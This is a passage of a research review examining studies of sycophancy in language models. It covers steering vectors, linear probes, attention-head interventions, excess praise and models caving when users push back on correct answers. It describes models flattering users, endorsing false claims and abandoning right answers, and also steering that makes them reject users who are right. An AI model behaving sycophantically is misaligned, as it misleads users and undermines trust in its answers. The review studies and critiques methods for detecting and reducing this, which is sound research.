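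For example, suppose a model represents agreement along (1, 0) and praise along (0, 1), and a coarse set of labels gives the vector δ = (1, 0.5). Adding δ raises the agreement score by 1 and the praise score by 0.5, even though the model represents the two separately. Successful steering with a vector from coarse labels is therefore no evidence that sycophancy has a single mechanism.

The theorem guarantees the sign of the change in a linear score but not its size, so the text the model writes might not change at all. It also applies to properties that nobody meant to include. If the labels in opinion data partly track a general tendency to say yes, a vector built from them must raise any linear score for saying yes. That may be why the vector that Heitkoetter and colleagues tested increased "True" answers even for wrong statements.

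The more precise vectors have the same problem. In the grid, sycophantic agreement always contains a wrong answer, but only one of the other three kinds of reply does. The sycophancy label therefore predicts falsehood, and the resulting vector must raise any linear score for falsehood that the model has.

### Shared agreement combined with truth

An invented example suggests that a model with a single agreement feature could have produced most of these results.

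Suppose the model has a direction **a** for agreeing with the user and a direction **t** for giving a true answer, at right angles to each other. It has no separate feature for sycophantic agreement. A reply's activation contains +**a** if the reply agrees with the user and −**a** if it disagrees, and +**t** if the answer is true and −**t** if it is false. The average activations for the four kinds of reply are then:

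| | True answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | **a** + **t** | **a** − **t** |
| Disagrees | −**a** + **t** | −**a** − **t** |

To get the sycophancy vector, we subtract the average of the other three cells from **a** − **t**. If the cells are equally large, that average is (−**a** + **t**)/3, so the vector is

(**a** − **t**) − (−**a** + **t**)/3 = (4/3)(**a** − **t**).

By the same calculation, the vector for genuine agreement is (4/3)(**a** + **t**). Their cosine is

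(|**a**|² − |**t**|²) / (|**a**|² + |**t**|²).

The cosine is close to 1 when **t** is very short and 0 when **a** and **t** have the same length. We can also calculate which lengths would produce the cosines in Qwen3 30B.

| Layers | Reported cosine | Length of **t** as a share of the length of **a** |
|---|---|---|
| 2–10 | about 0.99 | 0.07 |
| 20 | about 0.6 | 0.50 |
| 25 | about 0.07 | 0.93 |

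So the reported pattern could appear if the model represented agreement from the start and then added information about whether the answer was true. If the truth component later shrank relative to the agreement component, the directions would partly realign. Like the one for Llama 3.3 70B, an early classifier would also separate agreement from disagreement but could not distinguish sycophantic from genuine agreement.

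The steering results also fit this account. Adding **a** − **t** makes agreement more likely and a true answer less likely. When the user is wrong, both changes make the user's answer more likely, so sycophantic agreement rises. When the user is right, the first change makes the user's answer more likely and the second makes it less likely. These effects cancel if **a** and **t** are equally long, because (**a** − **t**) · (**a** + **t**) = |**a**|² − |**t**|² = 0, so genuine agreement does not change.

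A developer could still use such a vector to reduce sycophantic agreement selectively. But its selectivity would come from combining two general features, and would not show that the model has separate mechanisms for agreeing with false claims and true ones.

The subspace-removal test is harder to explain this way. If the relative lengths of **a** and **t** varied between datasets, the nine genuine-agreement vectors would together span both axes. Removing them would then remove **a** − **t** as well, yet sycophantic agreement remained detectable in the later layers. Perhaps the relative lengths hardly vary, or the model represents something else that the illustration leaves out. A small remnant of the original difference might also be enough for detection, because AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the replies.

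Some independent evidence supports the assumption that the directions for agreement and truth are perpendicular. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) derived a direction by comparing agreement with disagreement on contested opinions, where neither answer is factually correct. This direction was nearly perpendicular to one that separates false from true statements (absolute cosine below 0.14).

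Pandey also computed a "sycophancy" direction by comparing prompts in which the user is wrong with prompts in which the user is right. In individual attention heads, this direction had a cosine of 0.43–0.81 with the direction for false statements, depending on the model. In the illustration, whatever the two sets of prompts share cancels, and only the truth component remains. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, similarly object that heads identified from this contrast probably reflect truthfulness and not the user's opinion.

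Still, sycophantic agreement is unlikely to be just a representation of falsehood. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) compares a truthfulness direction with a sycophancy direction in Gemma 3. Steering along the truthfulness direction made answers more accurate but did little to stop the model from giving in to the user, while steering along the sycophancy direction made it give in less, with little effect on accuracy. The two directions shared about a third of their 32 most important attention heads. Vennemeyer and colleagues call the relation between sycophantic agreement and honesty or deception an open question.

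The two-feature account could be tested by adding the sycophancy vector while the model answers neutral questions. If the vector contains −**t**, the model should make more mistakes even though there is no user opinion to agree with. A dedicated feature for deferring to users should have little effect.

### What the filter leaves out

Because of the knowledge filter, genuine agreement in these data is never acceptance of a correction. The filter also makes it impossible to tell whether the direction **t** represents an answer being true or an answer matching what the model already believes. These differ only when the model's belief is wrong, which is when correction is needed.

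Suppose the model believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the user says that it is Canberra. Accepting the correction means agreeing with a true claim that conflicts with the model's belief. If **t** represents what the model believes, the activation for accepting the correction is **a** − **t**, the same as for sycophantic agreement. Subtracting the sycophancy vector would then make the model harder to correct, without affecting its agreement with users about claims it already believed.

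The outcome could differ if the model had some knowledge of the right answer, or if the user gave a reason that changed the model's belief before it replied. The model would then believe that Canberra is correct, and accepting the correction would look more like genuine agreement. A user who explains the mistake might therefore affect the activations very differently from one who only asserts the answer.

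The SycophancyEval test had no filter, so some of its true claims may have contradicted what the model believed. The 6.2% figure for replies that agreed with true claims does not separate those cases from ones where the model already knew the answer. The model also had not given an earlier answer for the user to correct.

### Factual and opinion sycophancy

Sycophantic agreement may have several forms. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compares conversations about facts with conversations about opinions. In the factual conversations, the user makes a false claim, the assistant corrects it, and the user pushes back, for example by saying "That's not correct." The model is sycophantic if it then accepts that the user was right. In the opinion conversations, it is sycophantic if it gives up a neutral position and endorses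 the user's view.

GPT-5-mini wrote the first exchange of each conversation, and the model under study wrote the reply to the pushback. GPT-5 then labelled the replies, and its labels matched a human annotator's on 88% of a sample of 100. From 3,000 conversations of each type, the researchers selected 500 sycophantic and 500 non-sycophantic examples, matched for average length. They trained probes and built difference-in-means vectors on one type of conversation, then applied them to the other. As a control, they trained a classifier on only the words of the replies.

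| Measure | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the factual and opinion vectors | 0.84 | −0.11 |
| AUROC on factual examples, factual probe | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| AUROC on factual examples, opinion probe | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| AUROC on factual examples, words only | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| AUROC on opinion examples, opinion probe | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| AUROC on opinion examples, factual probe | 0.91 | 0.61 |
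| AUROC on opinion examples, words only | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Change in factual sycophancy, factual vector (points) | 68 | 22 |
| Change in factual sycophancy, opinion vector (points) | 64 | 11 |
| Change in opinion sycophancy, opinion vector (points) | 80 | 59 |
| Change in opinion sycophancy, factual vector (points) | 82 | 19 |

In Gemma, either vector works for both types of conversation, but in Llama each works much better on its own type. Panickssery's idea that siding with a user on politics and repeating the user's factual mistakes share a direction may therefore be true of only some models.

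The Gemma result also fits the two-feature illustration. Factual sycophancy would be **a** − **t**, and opinion sycophancy would be **a**, because answers to opinion questions are not true or false. Their cosine would be 0.84 if **t** were about 65% as long as **a**. But the cosine between **a** and **a** − **t** cannot be negative in this illustration, so it cannot explain the Llama result. Either Llama handles the two situations differently, or the vectors reflect other differences between the conversations.

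Such differences could matter, because in Gemma the words-only classifier did almost as well as the probes, which read activations after the reply had ended. A probe that detected stock apologies would transfer easily from facts to opinions, whatever had caused the model to give in. The steering results are better evidence that the two types have something in common in Gemma, because the vectors changed what the model wrote.

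Baez and colleagues also tested whether Llama's separate vectors were useful in practice. With one combined vector, they could reduce factual sycophancy to 11% and opinion sycophancy to 14% before reply quality fell too far. With separate multipliers for the two vectors, they reached 9% and 7%. But in the factual conversations, the user who pushes back is always wrong, so a model could have achieved the same reductions by refusing all corrections.

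### Praise for the user's work

The finding that praise is separate from agreement is also narrower than it sounds, because the steering experiments measured praise only as compliments to the person. Vennemeyer and colleagues had the model complete "you are ..." with an adjective and classified the result.

In a later study, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, found that models more often flatter the user's work. They sorted praise by whether its target was the person ("You're brilliant"), the process ("You thought through this carefully") or the outcome ("That's a strong argument"). They then estimated how much praise the user deserved from the quality of the contribution and the ability one would expect of that user. A child who solves 5 + 5 deserves more praise than a mathematics professor who does. Only praise beyond the deserved amount counts as sycophantic:

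excess praise = max(0, observed praise − warranted praise).

They applied this measure to 13,200 combinations of user, contribution and prompt. Sycophantic praise appeared in 12.0% of replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.1% from GPT-5.4, 29.0% from Qwen3 30B and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. In all four models, most of it was praise for the outcome. Sycophantic praise was also far more common where there was no clear right answer. Claude's rate, for example, was 41.9% on moral reasoning and 0.3% on chemistry questions.

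The researchers acknowledge that what counts as too much praise is partly a matter of taste. The score's ranking of replies matched their own judgements well, with an AUROC of 0.919. It matched those of two experienced schoolteachers with no training in the method less well, with an AUROC of 0.843.

The 2025 steering experiments used simple facts and measured compliments to the person, which are not the kind of flattery models most often produce. A model can call a professor brilliant without taking a position on 18 − 12, but it is much harder to call a moral argument strong and nuanced without partly endorsing its conclusion. Praise for an argument may therefore share more with agreement than those compliments did. However, when Shapira and colleagues removed weights to reduce factual deference, this had no clear effect on social sycophancy, which includes validating users and avoiding criticism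 of them. This is some evidence that flattery and factual deference are separate more generally.

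## Whether steering against sycophancy also suppresses agreement with users who are right

A model that contradicted everyone would get a perfect score on any test in which the user is always wrong, so researchers who steer against sycophancy also need to test the model with users who are right. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, ran this test and found that steering also lowered agreement with true claims. This seems to conflict with the selective steering that Vennemeyer and colleagues reported.

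### Both sides of 25 topics

Buchan wrote two opposing claims for each of 25 topics. He prompted Llama 3 8B Instruct to act as a friend in a casual conversation and share its genuine opinion. The user then stated one of the claims and asked whether the model agreed, yes or no. Buchan ran each claim 20 times, with random sampling so that the answers could vary.

A topic counts as sycophantic if the model agrees with each side more than 60% of the time. Testing only one side can make a preference look like sycophancy. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies but only 16% of the time with the opposite claim, so it seems to have a fairly stable preference for books.

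Seven topics met the criterion. Six are matters of taste, such as cats versus dogs and tea versus coffee, and the seventh is whether sugar is as addictive as hard drugs. Agreeing with both cat lovers and dog lovers is inconsistent, but it doesn't require endorsing a false claim, so it differs from the sycophantic agreement that Vennemeyer and colleagues studied. When the user denied a well-known fact, for example by saying the Earth is flat, the model agreed less than 6% of the time.

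The steering vector comes from the residual stream at layer 8 of 32, at the last token before the reply:

v = mean(h when the model disagrees) − mean(h when the model agrees).

Adding v should therefore make the model disagree more. In the main test, Buchan added 2v. If the vector were specific to sycophancy, agreement with true claims would stay the same. The table shows the changes Buchan reports.

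| Type of topic | Number of topics | Example | Change in agreement, first claim | Change in agreement, second claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes with no expected preference | 6 | Cats or dogs make better pets | −92% | −75% |
| Opinions on which training may have created a preference | 7 | Remote or office work is better | −65% | −25% |
| Common misconceptions | 6 | Humans use 10% or most of their brains | −24% | −20% |
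| Well-known facts | 6 | The Earth is flat or round | Stayed near zero | −20% |

On the sycophantic topics, agreement fell by 88.9% from an average of 93.2%. On the true versions of well-known facts, it fell by 14.3% from an average of 95.7%. The second average appears to leave out one of the six facts, that humans and dinosaurs did not live at the same time, which the model accepted only 55% of the time. The average matches the listed rates for the other five. The 20% reduction in the table covers all six.

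Buchan also varied the steering strength. With v added once, the model agreed 33% of the time on sycophantic topics and 78% of the time on true facts. Adding 2v lowered these rates to 9% and 72%. A random direction produced a much smaller gap between the reduction on sycophantic topics and the reduction on true facts, 7.3 percentage points instead of 74.6, so disturbing the model in an arbitrary direction does not explain the pattern.

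### Opinions moved more than facts

The steering vector lowers both sycophantic agreement and agreement with users who are right, but by very different amounts. Buchan argues that the difference can't be because one had further to fall, since both started at similar rates.

However, twenty trials can't reliably distinguish a true rate of 95% from one of 99.9%, and the same push towards disagreement changes a rate much less when it starts near 100%. Lowering agreement from 93% to 9% divides its odds by about 134, and the same division would lower a rate of 99.9% only to about 88%. A uniform push towards disagreement could therefore produce a large gap.

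The results for misconceptions suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. Before steering, the model agreed with the true side of those topics only about 48% of the time on average. If it were the whole explanation, the same push should have almost eliminated that agreement, but it fell by just 20%. Factual agreement seems to resist this vector even when the model is unsure.

Steering shifted opinions more easily than facts, whether or not the opinions met the criterion for sycophancy. Of the seven topics in the second row of the table, only classical music versus pop met it, yet agreement with the first claim in each pair fell by 65% overall. Even if agreement that classical music is superior had fallen to zero, agreement on the other six topics must have fallen by more than half. The gap between 88.9% and 14.3% may therefore reflect the difference between opinions and facts more than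 the difference between sycophantic and genuine agreement.

Buchan prefers to explain the differences between topics by how readily the model agrees with both sides. The lower of the two agreement rates for each topic correlated with the effect of steering at 0.88 on the original topics and 0.84 on 12 new ones. Part of this correlation may be automatic, since steering can't reduce agreement with a claim the model already rejects. Zoos were a clear exception. The model often agreed both that they are unethical (73%) and that they are ethical (87%), but steering reduced its agreement by 24%, not the predicted 72%.

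The effect of steering on agreement with true facts also depended on the prompt. Buchan repeated part of the experiment without the friendly conversation, using three sycophantic topics and three well-known facts. Without it, the model agreed on the sycophantic topics only 5% of the time before steering, so there was almost no sycophancy to remove. Yet adding v once lowered agreement with the true facts to 70%, compared with 97% in the friendly version, from 100% in both. When the prompt cast the model as an expert, agreement fell to 93%. Each figure comes from about 30 replies, so the exact sizes are uncertain. Still, a developer can't assume that a vector with few side effects in one kind of conversation will be harmless in another.

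### Reading a distinction and acting on it

Buchan then asked whether the model represents the two kinds of agreement differently. He collected 149 activations from replies that agreed on sycophantic topics and 54 from replies that agreed with true facts. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. The ten main directions in each group span a ten-dimensional subspace, and Buchan compared the two subspaces by the angles θ₁, ..., θ₁₀ between them:

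similarity = (cos²θ₁ + ... + cos²θ₁₀) / 10.

The subspaces had a similarity of 0.153, on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). When Buchan randomly split the same 203 activations into groups of 149 and 54, the similarity averaged 0.317, with a standard deviation of 0.021. He concludes that the model distinguishes sycophantic agreement from factual agreement.

The activations differ, but this comparison doesn't show that sycophancy is the reason. One group comes from questions about pets, drinks and seasons, and the other from questions about vaccines, evolution and the moon landing. A random split mixes these topics, so both halves contain similar material. Splitting the questions by topic would probably lower the similarity even if the model agreed in the same way throughout. A better control would split the sycophantic topics into two groups, for example pets and drinks in one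 and seasons and cities in the other. The 203 activations also come from only 20 prompts, so the repeated trials add little independent evidence.

The subspaces aren't unrelated either. Two random ten-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space would have an average similarity of 10/4,096, or about 0.002.

Next, Buchan measured how much of the steering vector lies in each subspace. The sycophantic subspace contained 31.4% of the vector's squared length and the factual subspace 33.4%. The two shares were also nearly equal with five or twenty directions per subspace instead of ten. He describes the distinction as "readable" but not "writable", meaning we can detect it in the activations, but adding this vector does not let us change one kind of agreement alone.

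A two-dimensional example shows how steering against sycophancy can also suppress factual agreement, even when a probe can distinguish the two. Suppose the first coordinate represents agreement and the second represents the kind of agreement. Sycophantic agreement is at (1, 1), factual agreement is at (1, −1), and disagreement averages (−1, 0). A probe that reads the second coordinate can distinguish the two kinds of agreement perfectly. Their average is (1, 0), so the vector from pooled agreement to disagreement is (−2, 0). Adding it moves sycophantic agreement to (−1, 1) and factual agreement to (−1, −1). The probe can still tell them apart, but both now have the first coordinate of disagreement.

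To use the distinction, we could read the second coordinate first and steer only when it is positive. We could also look for another vector that the later layers respond to differently in the two cases. Neither is certain to work. The second coordinate might only encode the topic, and if the later layers don't use it, changing it will have no effect on the answer.

Buchan's results show that the distinction can't be exploited with one particular vector, but they don't rule out success with another. He acknowledges this and limits his conclusion to this kind of intervention in the residual stream. The vector lay almost equally in both subspaces, but this is hard to interpret because the subspaces capture how agreeing replies differ from one another, which may have little to do with what makes the model agree. The vector's effects on the two kinds of agreement were also far from equal.

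He suggests two possible reasons. The distinction might be clear in a few attention heads but diluted when their outputs combine in the residual stream. If so, steering individual heads should be more selective. Alternatively, the effects of steering might be similar at first and then diverge as the model writes its reply. If so, steering heads at a single layer should not help.

### Why selective steering worked in the other study

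Buchan's experiments differ from those of Vennemeyer and colleagues in several ways that could explain why only theirs produced selective steering.

**The contrast sets.** Buchan pooled all the replies that agreed, whereas Vennemeyer and colleagues built a separate vector for each behaviour. We can see the effect by returning to the illustration with a direction **a** for agreement and a direction **t** for truth. In Buchan's data, agreeing with a true fact is **a** + **t** and rejecting a false one is −**a** + **t**. For opinions, agreement is **a** and disagreement is −**a**. If a share p of the replies in each group concern facts, the vector is

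(−**a** + p**t**) − (**a** + p**t**) = −2**a**.

The truth component cancels because the model was nearly always right about the facts. The remaining vector points against agreement in general and has the same component along **a** + **t** as along **a** − **t**. The sycophancy vector of Vennemeyer and colleagues would instead be proportional to **a** − **t**, so steering with it can leave genuine agreement unchanged. Pooling could therefore make a vector unselective even in a model where selective steering is possible.

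In the largest model that Vennemeyer and colleagues steered, the effects first appeared around layer 20, where the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had begun to separate. Buchan steered at layer 8 because its activations best predicted agreement on unseen topics (an AUROC of 0.81, against 0.77 at layer 16 and 0.72 at layer 24). Steering at an early layer may affect only a general signal for agreement.

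Buchan also tested two later layers. At layer 16, the vector was again unselective, which is some evidence against this explanation. At layer 24, steering had almost no effect on either kind of agreement, so we can't tell whether selective steering is possible there. The similarity between the subspaces was 0.153 at both layer 8 and layer 24. We would expect it to fall with depth if the subspaces reflected the split that Vennemeyer and colleagues observed, so Buchan's subspaces may mainly reflect the topics.

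Vennemeyer and colleagues compared true and false claims about the same simple facts. Buchan compared opinions with facts, and this difference in topic may explain why the two kinds of agreement fell by such different amounts, but it doesn't explain why agreement with true claims fell at all.

The answer format may matter more here. Buchan's model answers yes or no, so any general push towards "no" shows up immediately. In the arithmetic questions, the model gives a number, and a push towards "no" doesn't directly favour a different number. A vector that looks selective on those questions might look less selective if the user asked, "Do you agree?"

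The model is probably the least important difference, since Vennemeyer and colleagues found selective effects in Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of Buchan's model. Buchan used a version compressed to four bits per weight, though, which may alter the activations. He also tried Mistral 7B, but steering reduced sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%, too little for a useful test of selectivity.

The contrast sets seem the most likely reason for the conflict, because pooling alone is enough to produce a general vector against agreement at any layer and in any model. To test this, researchers could build a pooled vector and a separate sycophancy vector from the same factual questions, then subtract each while the user makes true and false claims. They would need questions on which the model is often sycophantic, which rules out Buchan's well-known facts and Vennemeyer and colleagues' simple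 questions, because the models hardly ever endorsed the false versions.

### Vectors for sceptical roles

Kelkar and colleagues tested role vectors from a public library. Another team had made these vectors by recording a model's activations as it played a role and subtracting its activations as its usual assistant character. Kelkar and colleagues used sycophancy data to choose how strongly to apply the vectors.

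In the main test, a user gives an opinion on a philosophical question and the model chooses between two answers, one of which matches the user's. There are 300 questions, each shown with the answers in both orders. The main measure is

log p(matching answer) − log p(other answer).

The researchers also report how often the model prefers the matching answer. The table shows the changes, with the contrastive activation addition (CAA) vector for comparison.

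| Vector | Gemma 2 27B, log-probability gap | Gemma 2 27B, rate (points) | Qwen 3 32B, log-probability gap | Qwen 3 32B, rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | −0.88 | −8.9 | −1.97 | −20.9 |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −9.6 | −1.82 | −18.1 |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 | −2.27 | −16.6 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 | −1.70 | −4.4 |
| Average of the three roles as a share of CAA | 68% | 103% | 98% | 62% |

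The figures of 68% and 98% refer only to the log-probability gap. Measured by how often the model sides with the user, the roles do slightly better than CAA in Gemma and considerably worse in Qwen. The two measures can differ because steering can greatly weaken the preference for the user's answer without reversing it, as the Judge vector usually did in Qwen.

Random vectors of the same strength narrowed Qwen's gap by 0.76 on average, about 40% of the average for the three roles.

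The philosophical questions have no agreed answer, so none of this shows whether the steered model can still agree with a user who is right. The evidence for that comes from the Qwen test, which used eight true and eight false claims. With the Skeptic, Judge or CAA vector, the model gave the correct fact in all 16 replies. With Devil's Advocate, it did so in 13, and the other three replies, including one to a true claim, did not settle whether the claim was true.

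Only the eight true claims test whether the model agrees with users who are right, and eight is a small sample. The model agreed with all eight, but a model that failed on 31% of such claims would still get all eight right about one time in twenty.

The grading was also lenient for this purpose because it checked only whether a reply stated the correct fact. A model could tell a correct user "I must respectfully disagree", then state the same fact, and pass. Some accepted replies contained other errors or misleadingly agreed with a false premise. The AI reviewer knew which vector had produced each reply and saw only excerpts. Across all conditions, 99 of the 144 excerpts had reached the 500-character limit.

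An earlier keyword-based count gave very different scores, with 14 out of 16 for Judge, 13 for Skeptic, 12 for the unsteered model and 9 for CAA. Kelkar and colleagues replaced it because it missed correct answers, such as a reply in which the CAA-steered model agreed that 2 + 2 = 4, which was counted as hedging. The new scoring is more sensible, but it removed the role vectors' apparent advantage over CAA. The results are encouraging for Qwen on easy facts, but they provide no evidence that role vectors protect agreement with correct users better than CAA does.

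### Two newer methods without a test of correct users

In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) looked for features that become more active as sycophancy increases. They had a model write a neutral reply, then rewrite it in three progressively more sycophantic versions and three progressively less sycophantic ones. A sparse autoencoder for layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B turned the activations into 65,536 possible features. The researchers kept those whose average activation never fell from one level to the next in either direction. To reduce sycophancy, they set selected features to zero or pushed them the opposite way.

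The evaluation used 50 scenarios in which users describe themselves and ask for an opinion. An AI judge checked the steered model's responses for three kinds of sycophancy: validating the user, being indirect, and accepting the user's framing. The score is the fraction of these that the judge finds. The best version of the method scored 0.33, the same as a prompt telling the model not to be sycophantic, while persona vectors scored 0.43. The evaluation did not measure agreement with users who are right, so a model that never validated anyone would do well on it.

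The features also seem to capture flattery rather than agreement. Their combined activation had a correlation of 0.75 with ratings of overt flattery, but only 0.03 with ratings of conforming to the user's beliefs and of failing to correct false assumptions. Random sets of features did no worse on those two ratings. This is because even the most sycophantic training replies, which address users as supreme beings, scored 4 out of 4 for flattery but only 0.96 for conforming to beliefs and 0 for failing to correct errors. Turning these features off might therefore leave agreement with correct users intact, but it might also do little to reduce sycophantic agreement.

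Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, warn explicitly that a model can become too reluctant to accept valid opinions. They used PCA on 200 pairs of prompts to find a subspace in which sycophantic and honest answers differ. Their method does not add a fixed vector. It splits each activation, measured from a reference point μ, into a part s inside the subspace and a remainder r, and rescales both:

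h′ = μ + β²s + βr.

Setting β to 1 changes nothing. Higher values generally reduced sycophancy and lower values increased it. Across three models and three sets of multiple-choice questions, the largest reduction averaged 15.4 percentage points, compared with 13.2 for CAA. Sycophancy also varied much more predictably with β than with CAA's multiplier.

The researchers warn that steering against sycophancy could also suppress agreement with users who are right, but the tests can't detect this. In the multiple-choice questions, the user always suggests an option other than the one the model chose on its own, so the answer counted as honest always disagrees with the user. Users who are right appear only in example conversations that the researchers put into the prompt for a rival method.

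The tests also included two sets of open-ended questions, with 30 examples each. One asks for views on survey questions that have no correct answer. The other uses stories in which the narrator has behaved badly but claims to be innocent. With β at 1.5 or more, Qwen 2.5 7B gave an honest reply to every story that the judge could classify, but a model that blamed every narrator would get the same score.

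Another problem is that Chen and colleagues count an answer as honest if it matches the model's original choice and as sycophantic if it matches the user's suggestion. The suggestion is wrong in their examples, but their definitions don't require this. If the model's first choice was wrong and the user suggested the right answer, accepting the correction would count as sycophancy. Increasing β to improve the score could then make the model keep its own mistakes.

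## Directions and attention heads behind caving under pushback

To show that caving and repair share an internal cause, researchers first need to find one for caving. Several teams have looked, mostly in models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, and they disagree about where it is. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the user says in each experiment and which conversations the researchers compare.

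### Steering a few attention heads

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (January 2026) tested Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B on questions from TruthfulQA, then challenged their answers with wording such as "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" Gemma kept a right answer in 31% of the conversations, kept a wrong one in 36%, changed a right answer to a wrong one in 21%, and corrected a wrong answer in 11%.

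Linear probes were trained to tell caving from holding firm, using the residual stream and MLP output at each layer and the output of each attention head. In Gemma, the best residual-stream probe was 99.6% accurate and the best MLP probe 97.3%. Only a small group of attention heads, mostly in the middle layers, gave high accuracy.

These figures may overstate how well activations predict caving. The paper doesn't specify which token the probes read, and its sample data pairs a reply that caves with one that holds firm in the same conversation. If the probes read the replies, they could have detected an answer the model had already written.

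Steering a few of the middle-layer attention heads away from caving worked better than steering the residual stream or the MLPs, especially in Llama. Steering the residual stream or the MLPs had erratic effects, and steering several MLP layers at once often made the text incoherent.

The researchers report how often the steered models caved but not how often they repaired their answers. We can calculate the repair rate because every right second answer was either right at first and kept, or wrong at first and repaired. Without steering, 52.4% of Gemma's first answers were right and it lost 40.7% of those, so 31.1% of all its answers were right both times. Its accuracy after the challenge was 42.6%, so the remaining 11.5% of all answers must be repairs, or about 24% of the answers that were wrong at first. The table gives the results of this calculation, assuming a test set of 164 questions,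 which fits the published percentages.

| Intervention | Gemma, caving | Gemma, repair | Llama, caving | Llama, repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 24.4% | 51.7% | 25.3% |
| Random direction, heads | 45.1% | 30.5% | 42.7% | 17.3% |
| Probe direction, residual stream | 41.2% | 34.2% | 44.2% | 20.5% |
| Probe direction, heads | 34.4% | 39.2% | 25.0% | 22.5% |

Steering the heads halved caving in Llama but hardly changed repair. If both depended on one tendency to yield, repair should have fallen too. However, each repair rate comes from only about 80 wrong answers, and even steering along a random direction changed it by six to eight points. In Gemma, repair appeared to rise, but caving fell too little for that to mean much. The user also never suggested an answer, so the test did not measure how steering affects acceptance of a correction the user supplies.

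The same steering had smaller effects on MMLU and the ARC science questions, where it lowered caving by 0.9 to 7.6 points.

The researchers compared the 32 heads in Gemma that best predicted caving with the 32 that predicted it worst. While the model wrote its second answer, the best predictors attended mainly to the user's objection and the model's own apology, whereas the worst spread their attention over the whole conversation. This suggests that the best predictors pass information about the user's doubt into the reply. But the measurements start with the apology, so part of the pattern may be a result of caving rather than its cause.

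Within individual heads, the caving direction is only slightly opposed to the truthfulness direction that the same team tested (average cosine −0.22), so it is also not simply the reverse of that direction.

### Matched questions, shuffled labels and a positive control

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) ran a stricter test in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*. They asked Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B trivia questions, then challenged each answer in four ways: simple doubt, a claim of expertise, an expression of distress, and a claim that everyone else disagreed. None of the challenges suggested an alternative answer. Qwen caved in 41.8% of the conversations that began with a right answer, and Llama caved in 43.1%. The models corrected only 12.5% and 14.0% of their wrong answers, respectively.

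The researchers recorded the residual stream at the last token before the second reply, when the model had not yet written anything that could reveal the outcome. They then looked for a difference-in-means direction that separated caving from holding firm.

A simple comparison of all the conversations could be misleading. Suppose a model caves mostly on questions about medieval history and holds firm on questions about football. The resulting direction might separate history from football and still appear to predict caving. Aamir and Bin Adil therefore used matched questions, on which the model caved to at least one challenge and withstood at least one other. They took the difference within each question and averaged over the Q matched questions:

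w = (1/Q) Σ [mean(h when the model caved) − mean(h when it held firm)].

To test the direction, they left out one question, computed w from the others and used it to score the conversations about the missing question. They repeated this for every question.

This step matters because a difference in means can fit noise. In a pilot with 52 conversations about 13 questions, the direction had an AUROC of 0.81 on the data used to build it but 0.53 on held-out questions. Each activation in Qwen has 1,536 coordinates, so some direction will separate almost any two groups when there are this few examples.

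The permutation null shows how high a score chance can produce. The researchers shuffled the labels "caved" and "held firm" among the conversations about each question, then repeated the whole procedure 20 times. They set the threshold at the mean of these scores plus two standard deviations, which for Qwen was 0.504 + 2 × 0.035 = 0.574. They had also decided in advance that a direction needed an AUROC of at least 0.70 to be usable.

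Neither model passed. Qwen's best layer scored 0.582, just above its threshold for chance, and Llama's scored 0.548, below its threshold of 0.581.

As a positive control, Aamir and Bin Adil used the same method to find a direction that separates prompts with pushback from prompts without it. Such a direction should certainly exist. The AUROC was 1.000 in both models, so the method can find a strong direction. But pushback is obvious from the text, so this control doesn't show that the method would detect a subtler direction.

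### A usable direction in larger models

A follow-up, *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (Aamir and Bin Adil, November 2026), applied the test to eight models, using 568 questions and five wordings of each type of challenge. Only the three models with at least 7 billion parameters reached 0.70.

| Model | Matched questions | Best AUROC | Threshold for chance | Caving | Repair | Caving ÷ repair |
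|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 17 | 0.678 | 0.686 | 17.9% | 3.6% | 5.0 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 61 | 0.632 | 0.580 | 31.0% | 7.9% | 3.9 |
| Qwen 3B | 66 | 0.617 | 0.572 | 23.7% | 13.3% | 1.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 75 | 0.778 | 0.574 | 18.3% | 19.4% | 0.9 |
| Qwen 14B | 61 | 0.720 | 0.618 | 15.1% | 22.9% | 0.7 |
| Llama 1B | 84 | 0.569 | 0.559 | 34.6% | 9.7% | 3.6 |
| Llama 3B | 84 | 0.655 | 0.603 | 44.2% | 17.8% | 2.5 |
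| Llama 8B | 84 | 0.710 | 0.602 | 31.9% | 33.3% | 1.0 |

A usable direction therefore seems to appear somewhere between 3 and 8 billion parameters. But the 0.70 cutoff is a convention, and Llama 8B barely passes it even at the best of about 30 layers. Llama 3B scores not much lower, at 0.655. The three Llama models also aren't independent, because Meta made the two smaller ones by pruning the 8B model and training them on its outputs.

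Matching by question still does not control for the type of challenge. Each question appeared only once with each type, so when the model caved in one conversation and held firm in another about the same question, the user had always said something different. Qwen 7B caved on 49 questions after simple doubt but not after an emotional appeal, and did the reverse on only 15. The direction could therefore partly represent the type of challenge.

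In Qwen 7B, 57% of the attention heads in the first layer scored above their own chance thresholds, compared with 25% in the middle third of the network. Heads in the first layer have barely begun to combine information from different words, so their scores probably reflect the wording rather than whether the model is about to cave.

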